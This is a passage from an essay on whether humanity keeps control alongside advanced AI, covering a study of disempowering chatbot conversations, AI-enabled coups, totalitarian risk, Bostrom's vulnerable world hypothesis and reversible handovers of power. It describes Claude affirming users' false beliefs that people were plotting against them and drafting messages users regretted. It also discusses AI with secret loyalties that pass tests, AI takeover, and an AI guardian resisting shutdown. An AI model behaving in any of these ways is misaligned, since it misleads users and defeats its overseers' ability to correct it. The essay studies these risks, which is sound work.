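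Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that most possible goals include no concern for people at all, and that an AI without such concern would not give up even a billionth of its resources to spare them. The disagreement is largely about whether training on human data and human feedback gives an AI system any concern for people. If it gives even a trace, it matters a great deal that sparing people would take so few resources.

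If an AI cared only a little about people, that might not be enough for them to live well. People are fond of dogs, yet they have bred pugs that struggle to breathe. An AI that liked having people around might keep only a few thousand of them, or alter them to be easier to please. They would then survive without running their own lives, and according to most objective-list theories of well-being, they would not be flourishing.

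The argument that supporting people would take little of a ruler's resources also assumes that the ruler is secure enough to be generous. If thousands of AI-run firms and governments competed, any that left good farmland to people might be outcompeted by those that didn't. Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, puts a 50% probability on a similar outcome, in which humanity gradually hands the Earth over to AI and goes extinct through pollution, exhausted resources or war. He expects the process to begin with industries that can sustain themselves without people. Few other writers would put the probability so high, but his scenario doesn't require any AI to want people dead.

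### Evidence from conversations with a chatbot

Researchers can't yet observe an economy that machines run for themselves, but they can observe whether people who use AI systems hand over the running of their own lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The two lead authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two of their co-authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

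They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Losing a skill doesn't count in itself, so someone who relies on satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars is no less empowered. Because the researchers could seldom tell from a single conversation what a person truly values, they mainly measured the *potential* for such disempowerment. One of Anthropic's models rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

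Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot might badly distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude told users they were right to believe that relatives or intelligence agencies were plotting against them. Severe potential for distorted values or actions appeared in one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use.

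Actual harm is harder to detect. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018%, signs that they had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret following advice don't always return to say so. The researchers also calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort users' beliefs.

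The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over the period, though this could be because different people were leaving ratings. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. They also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but below-average ratings to those in which they seemed to have acted against their values. People may therefore approve of losing some control over their lives as long as they don't notice it, so their contentment is weak evidence that they still have that control.

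The results are limited as evidence about individuals, because Sharma and colleagues studied only one chatbot and could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next. They also did not compare the chatbot with the other places people take their problems, such as a friend, a horoscope or an online forum, which may distort beliefs just as often.

The results show even less about humanity's influence over civilisation. Every user could have accurate beliefs and act on their own values, and still lose their job to a machine and their control over the government. A million people could also take bad advice about their relationships without humans losing any control over laws or armies. Sharma and colleagues suggest one possible connection. People who work with AI could displace people who work alone if they produce things faster and more cheaply, even though those things reflect human values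 less well. Testing this would require evidence from companies and governments. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much popular culture people still create, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand.

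## Whether human control secures survival and flourishing

Keeping human control of companies, laws and culture would not guarantee humanity's long-term survival, even if AI systems never did more than people told them to. Humanity would be alive for as long as it held control, but people in control can still destroy themselves later. Humans have had sole control of nuclear weapons since 1945, and Michael Nielsen (2026) of the Astera Institute recalls in *Which Future?* that on at least two occasions one person's decision stopped a full-scale nuclear exchange.

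The safety of human control depends partly on how many people share it. If only a few people rule, they may mistreat everyone else, but if control is spread so widely that billions of people can each do enormous harm, somebody probably will.

### How a few people could seize power

Anyone who has tried to seize a country has needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove that need.

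A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. A developer could build a *secret loyalty* into its systems, so that they pass every test and serve customers well until the company's chief executive tells them to act. If several armies had bought these systems, the chief executive could disarm them all at once. A company or government agency could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons before anyone else had comparable systems.

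Each route needs a different defence. Systems that refuse illegal orders would stop the head of state but would do little against a secret loyalty. Outside inspectors would have to find that. Sharing access to the best systems among several institutions would make a monopoly harder to establish, but it would also spread dangerous abilities more widely.

A would-be dictator who used AI to seize power might not keep it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that he would have to trust his AI systems to carry out the coup, and couldn't easily have people supervise them during it. If the systems had aims of their own, the coup would give them an excellent opportunity to take power themselves.

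### How long their rule could last

Totalitarian regimes, which try to control every part of life, have mostly been short-lived. The economist Bryan Caplan asks on Econlib (2005) whether this was inherent in such regimes or just luck. He thinks a regime's lifespan depends mainly on succession, because the next leaders may not believe in the system. A regime with free neighbours has to let some future leaders learn from them, or it will fall dangerously behind. But a young official who goes abroad to study engineering also sees how well people live there, and may come home a reformer.

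A world government would have no rival states to fall behind, so it could keep every future leader away from outside ideas. *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom* quotes Caplan's suggestion that a regime might protect itself with genetic tests instead of searching for sceptical thoughts, since political orientation is partly genetic. Technology that stopped ageing could also help such a regime, because its rulers would have little need for successors.

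Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand (Econlib, 2008). Spread evenly, that is about half a percentage point per century. He admits that the figure involves a lot of guesswork.

If one person or a small group ruled, humans would still be in charge of civilisation, but nearly everyone's fate would depend on those rulers. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that a society under a permanent dictator could be anywhere from the worst possible to the best possible, depending on what the dictator wanted. Survival wouldn't be certain either, because a dictator whose machines did all the work would need nobody else and might let the population dwindle to his family and friends.

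### Whether a human dictator would be better than an AI

Many people would prefer a human dictator to an AI one, because a human at least knows what hunger and friendship are like. Davidson (2025) leans toward the opposite view in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, though he calls the essay a rough research note.

Davidson first compares ordinary humans with ordinary AI systems. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and people still often gain from behaving badly. AI companies reward their systems for seeming kind and honest, and can monitor them much more closely than anyone can a child. Davidson judged the AI models of early 2025 to be more patient, honest and selfless than people are.

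Later AI systems may be less kind. Davidson thinks they may learn mostly from automated tasks, such as writing software, that a program grades. Such training could reward a system for making progress minute by minute and avoiding anything the task doesn't require. An AI with those drives might waste much of the future on things nobody values, though Davidson expects it would still create a lot that people would recognise as good.

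An ordinary human doesn't seize power, and perhaps an ordinary AI wouldn't either. Davidson therefore asks what to expect of those that would. Suppose values are scored from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), with humans spread evenly between 40 and 60, and AI systems, about which we know less, spread evenly between 20 and 100. The average human scores 50 and the average AI 60. If only those scoring below 45 would seize power, human dictators would average 42.5 and AI dictators 32.5. AI systems could therefore have better values than humans on average and still make worse dictators.

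Davidson thinks this picture is not quite right, because whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how much they respect the law and other people's freedom, and less on their long-term goals. An AI might want good things for people and take over to provide them. Its takeover would prove that training had failed to make it accept human control, but would be only moderate evidence that training had given it bad aims.

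People who seize power are also more likely than average to be narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and some are cruel for pleasure or revenge, which Davidson considers less likely in an AI. A dictator with total power might behave better than he did while seizing it, since he would have less to gain from hurting people. Davidson also gives a lot of weight to competence. An AI that could take over the world would have to be extremely capable, so it would be less likely to blunder into a disastrous exchange of threats. A human dictator could avoid the same blunders if he followed advice from AI.

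Others have reached the opposite conclusion from similar considerations. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had thought about the question before and decided that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

Part of the disagreement may be about which goal matters most. Someone who wants as much value as possible from the whole future can reasonably care more about a ruler's wisdom than its species. Someone who mainly wants *Homo sapiens* to continue has a stronger reason to prefer a human ruler, who will probably want human company. Davidson notes, however, that some people may not care about human extinction in itself. For people who want a say in how they live together, both outcomes are terrible, and the better one may be the ruler they would have more chance of removing.

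### When anyone can destroy a city

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes the main danger of spreading power as widely as possible to avoid concentrating it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We can't put a ball back, because we can't uninvent a technology.

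Nuclear weapons are grey because they require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but the method would have leaked or someone else would have rediscovered it. Extortionists, nihilists and people curious to see what happens would soon have been blowing up cities.

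According to the *vulnerable world hypothesis*, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world can't reliably stop states from harming one another, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

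The number of people who have a weapon that could kill everyone affects how likely somebody is to use one. Suppose each owner has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in any year. If nine people have one, the chance that somebody uses it that year is about one in 110,000. If a million people have one, the chance is 63%, and if everybody does, it is almost 100%. This assumes that all the owners are equally reliable and decide independently, but nine tyrants might be much more dangerous than nine people chosen at random.

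The danger can also come from states, or from ordinary people who mean no harm. In one of Bostrom's examples, whichever country strikes first wins, so each is tempted to attack. In another, the climate is much more sensitive than it really is, and millions of people ruin it by doing things that benefit each of them slightly.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. By "devastation" he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no technology would ever threaten the survival of the species. Showing that widespread power threatens survival requires a stronger version, in which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe.

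### Remedies that concentrate power

Bostrom thinks the milder remedies can help but can't protect against every black ball. Governments could delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but for some weapons there may never be a good defence. They could also try to reduce the number of people who want to destroy civilisation, but he estimates that halving that number might cut the risk from such people by only 5% or 10%, because a handful of them could be enough.

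He concludes that general protection would require very effective policing within states and strong global governance between them. In his most extreme illustration, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI systems analyse the recordings and alert human officers, who can send a drone or the police. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, governments could monitor everyone for less than 1% of world output. They would have to build the system early, because a dangerous discovery might leave them only days or hours to respond.

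Humanity as a whole would keep its power under these measures, since humans would run the system, but most people would lose power to the officials in charge. The system would also be very useful to a future dictator. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". He says his argument is one reason in favour of such measures, and that its strength depends roughly on how probable the hypothesis is. He does not judge whether the measures would be worthwhile overall.

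Caplan worries that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could cause a worse one. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people can escape a bad national government by moving abroad, but nobody could move away from a bad world government. IEET's *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* argues instead that the lack of effective global governance already causes far more problems than having it would. It claims that anarchy in Somalia affected the average person more than Stalin's worst excesses did in the Soviet Union. Even if that is right, a permanent world government might be worse than either, because Stalin's rule ended when he died and the Soviet Union always had rivals.

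Some defences don't require mass surveillance. Nielsen prefers to ask *how* vulnerable the world is, rather than whether it is vulnerable, because the answer depends on technology and the institutions that guide it. He compares the problem to fire. By 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, much of it on better materials and building codes, rather than trying to make matches safe for every user. High-security laboratory space costs only a small multiple of the price of San Francisco property, so protecting ordinary buildings against engineered diseases might be affordable if such diseases became common enough.

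Measures like these reduce the conflict between survival and widespread power, because clean air in a building protects people without giving anybody control over them. But they may not remove the conflict. Nielsen admits that it is much easier to start a fire than to defend against one, and clean air would not help against a cheap nuclear bomb.

### What a safer world government would be worth

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi illustrate this conflict with a hypothetical example in which terrorists have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone, creating a 1% chance that humanity goes extinct this century. A strong world government would reduce that chance to zero, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times.

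If the future is worth 100 without the world government, as long as humanity survives, the expected values are:

Without it: 0.99 × 100 = 99

With it: 1 × 95 = 95

Governments that want to maximise expected value should therefore refuse. Someone who cared only about survival, or who followed Maxipok and looked only at the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, would accept.

Small changes in the numbers can change the result. A world government that eliminates the risk is worth having if the percentage risk is greater than the percentage of value it destroys.

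| Extinction risk without a world government | Loss of value with one | Expected value without | Expected value with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 99 | 95 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 99 | 99.5 |
| 5% | 5% | 95 | 95 |
| 20% | 5% | 80 | 95 |
| 20% | 40% | 80 | 60 |

The example covers the risk in only one century, whereas the loss of value goes on forever. Suppose the same 1% risk returned every century until someone invented a defence, and nearly all the value of the future lay beyond that point. The chance of survival would be 95.1% after five centuries and 94.1% after six, so the world government, with its 5% loss of value, would be the better choice if the danger was going to last six centuries or more. If people could dissolve it once the danger had passed, they would lose very little by forming it, since the 5% loss would apply to only a small part of the future.

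The 5% figure also assumes that the government stays fairly decent. If there is a 10% chance that it becomes a permanent tyranny, and such a future is worth nothing, the expected value of forming the government is 0.9 × 95, or 85.5. Forming it then makes sense only if the extinction risk is above 14.5%.

Someone who values self-government for its own sake will count a further loss. Suppose she thinks the 5% covers only the effects on diversity and daily freedom, and subtracts another 20 points because nations would no longer govern themselves. The future under the world government is then worth 75 to her. If the risk of extinction without it were 20%, she would refuse the world government, since the alternative would be worth 80. If the risk were 30%, she would accept, since the alternative would be worth only 70. Bostrom similarly says that people who value living in a sovereign state may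 reasonably prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

She might also reject the assumption that a world government reduces self-government. No country can prevent a world war or a pandemic alone, so a democratic world government could give people more control over them than they have now, even though each nation would have less power. Whether that is a good exchange depends largely on whether voters could later remove the government.

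### Viatopia

MacAskill proposes that humanity should aim for a state from which it could find a final destination, rather than choose one now. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines a viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He compares it to the education of a teenager who doesn't yet know what she wants to do with her life but will have more options if she does well at school.

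MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which aims at a particular ideal society. People have often been sure they knew what such a society would look like, and their descendants have usually been appalled. He also contrasts it with solving urgent problems one at a time, which the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism. MacAskill thinks protopianism won't be enough when superintelligence brings many huge problems at once, because people will need some way to decide which matter most.

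A viatopia would have things that are useful whatever people turn out to want, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and help better arguments win over time.

MacAskill's list, which he offers as a provisional sketch, includes little about who would hold power. A society could have everything on it while AI systems made all the large decisions, as long as the systems kept studying what was good and changed course when they learned more. That society might meet the definition of a viatopia. But the people in it could not steer it, and option value would give them no reason to think their own survival mattered to the outcome.

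One item could make it harder for people to regain power. MacAskill wants viatopian structures to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. That stability would help keep out dictators, but it would also hinder reformers if the structures turned out to be mistaken. As a partial answer, *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that major international laws could lapse unless governments renew them. MacAskill and Assadi also recommend sharing power over advanced AI among several countries and companies, and temporarily banning space settlement. These measures leave more of the decision to later generations. Sharing power makes a dictatorship less likely, but it may make dangerous technology harder to control.

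### Whether people could take back what they hand over

In several hopeful pictures of life with superintelligence, people hand over some decisions and keep others. These pictures differ in how much people could still decide and how easily they could change their minds.

| Arrangement | What people still decide | Whether they could take back the rest |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems give advice, and people decide. | Everything, at least formally | There is little to take back, as long as people can still judge the advice and refuse it. |
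| An AI guardian prevents catastrophes and does nothing else. | Everything the guardian considers harmless | Only if the guardian accepts its own removal |
| AI systems govern for people's benefit. | Their private lives | Only if the systems return power when asked and people still know how to govern |
| Humans keep Earth, and AI systems take the rest of the galaxy. | Most of what happens on Earth | Probably not, because the AI civilisation would be much stronger |

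People keep the most formal authority when AI only advises them. But if the advice is nearly always better than their own judgement, they may stop checking it and have authority in name only. They would also find it hard to take back control if voting and consumer choice had weakened as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

The guardian seems a good compromise because it protects survival and leaves the rest to people, but much depends on who decides what counts as a catastrophe. If the guardian decides, it might begin by forbidding engineered viruses, then research that could lead to them, then criticism that could weaken support for its rules. It would see a campaign to switch it off as especially dangerous, because the viruses could return without a guardian.

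*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought whose supporters hold that if people activate a superintelligent AI before solving alignment, they will never be able to regain control of it or change its goals. On this view, a clause letting people dismiss their AI government would return power to them only if the AI already wanted to obey it. People would therefore have to make the handover reversible before handing over power.

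However, a perfectly *corrigible* AI, meaning one willing to accept correction from people, would let humanity take back power but would also obey a dictator who gained control of it. Forethought recommends work on giving AI systems good values as well as on making them corrigible. An AI with good values of its own might refuse to take part in a coup, but it might also refuse to step down if it thought people were making a mistake.

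A rule about *who* can correct the AI could reduce this conflict. Suppose that removing a guardian required the consent of three-quarters of all countries and then a second vote two years later. Neither a terrorist group nor a president who wanted to rule the world could remove it, but humanity as a whole could, provided that the vote was honest and the guardian complied with the result. Countries could also run hospitals, power grids and courts without AI for a week every year to check that they could cope if the guardian were removed. If they couldn't, they might find out in time to train more doctors and engineers.
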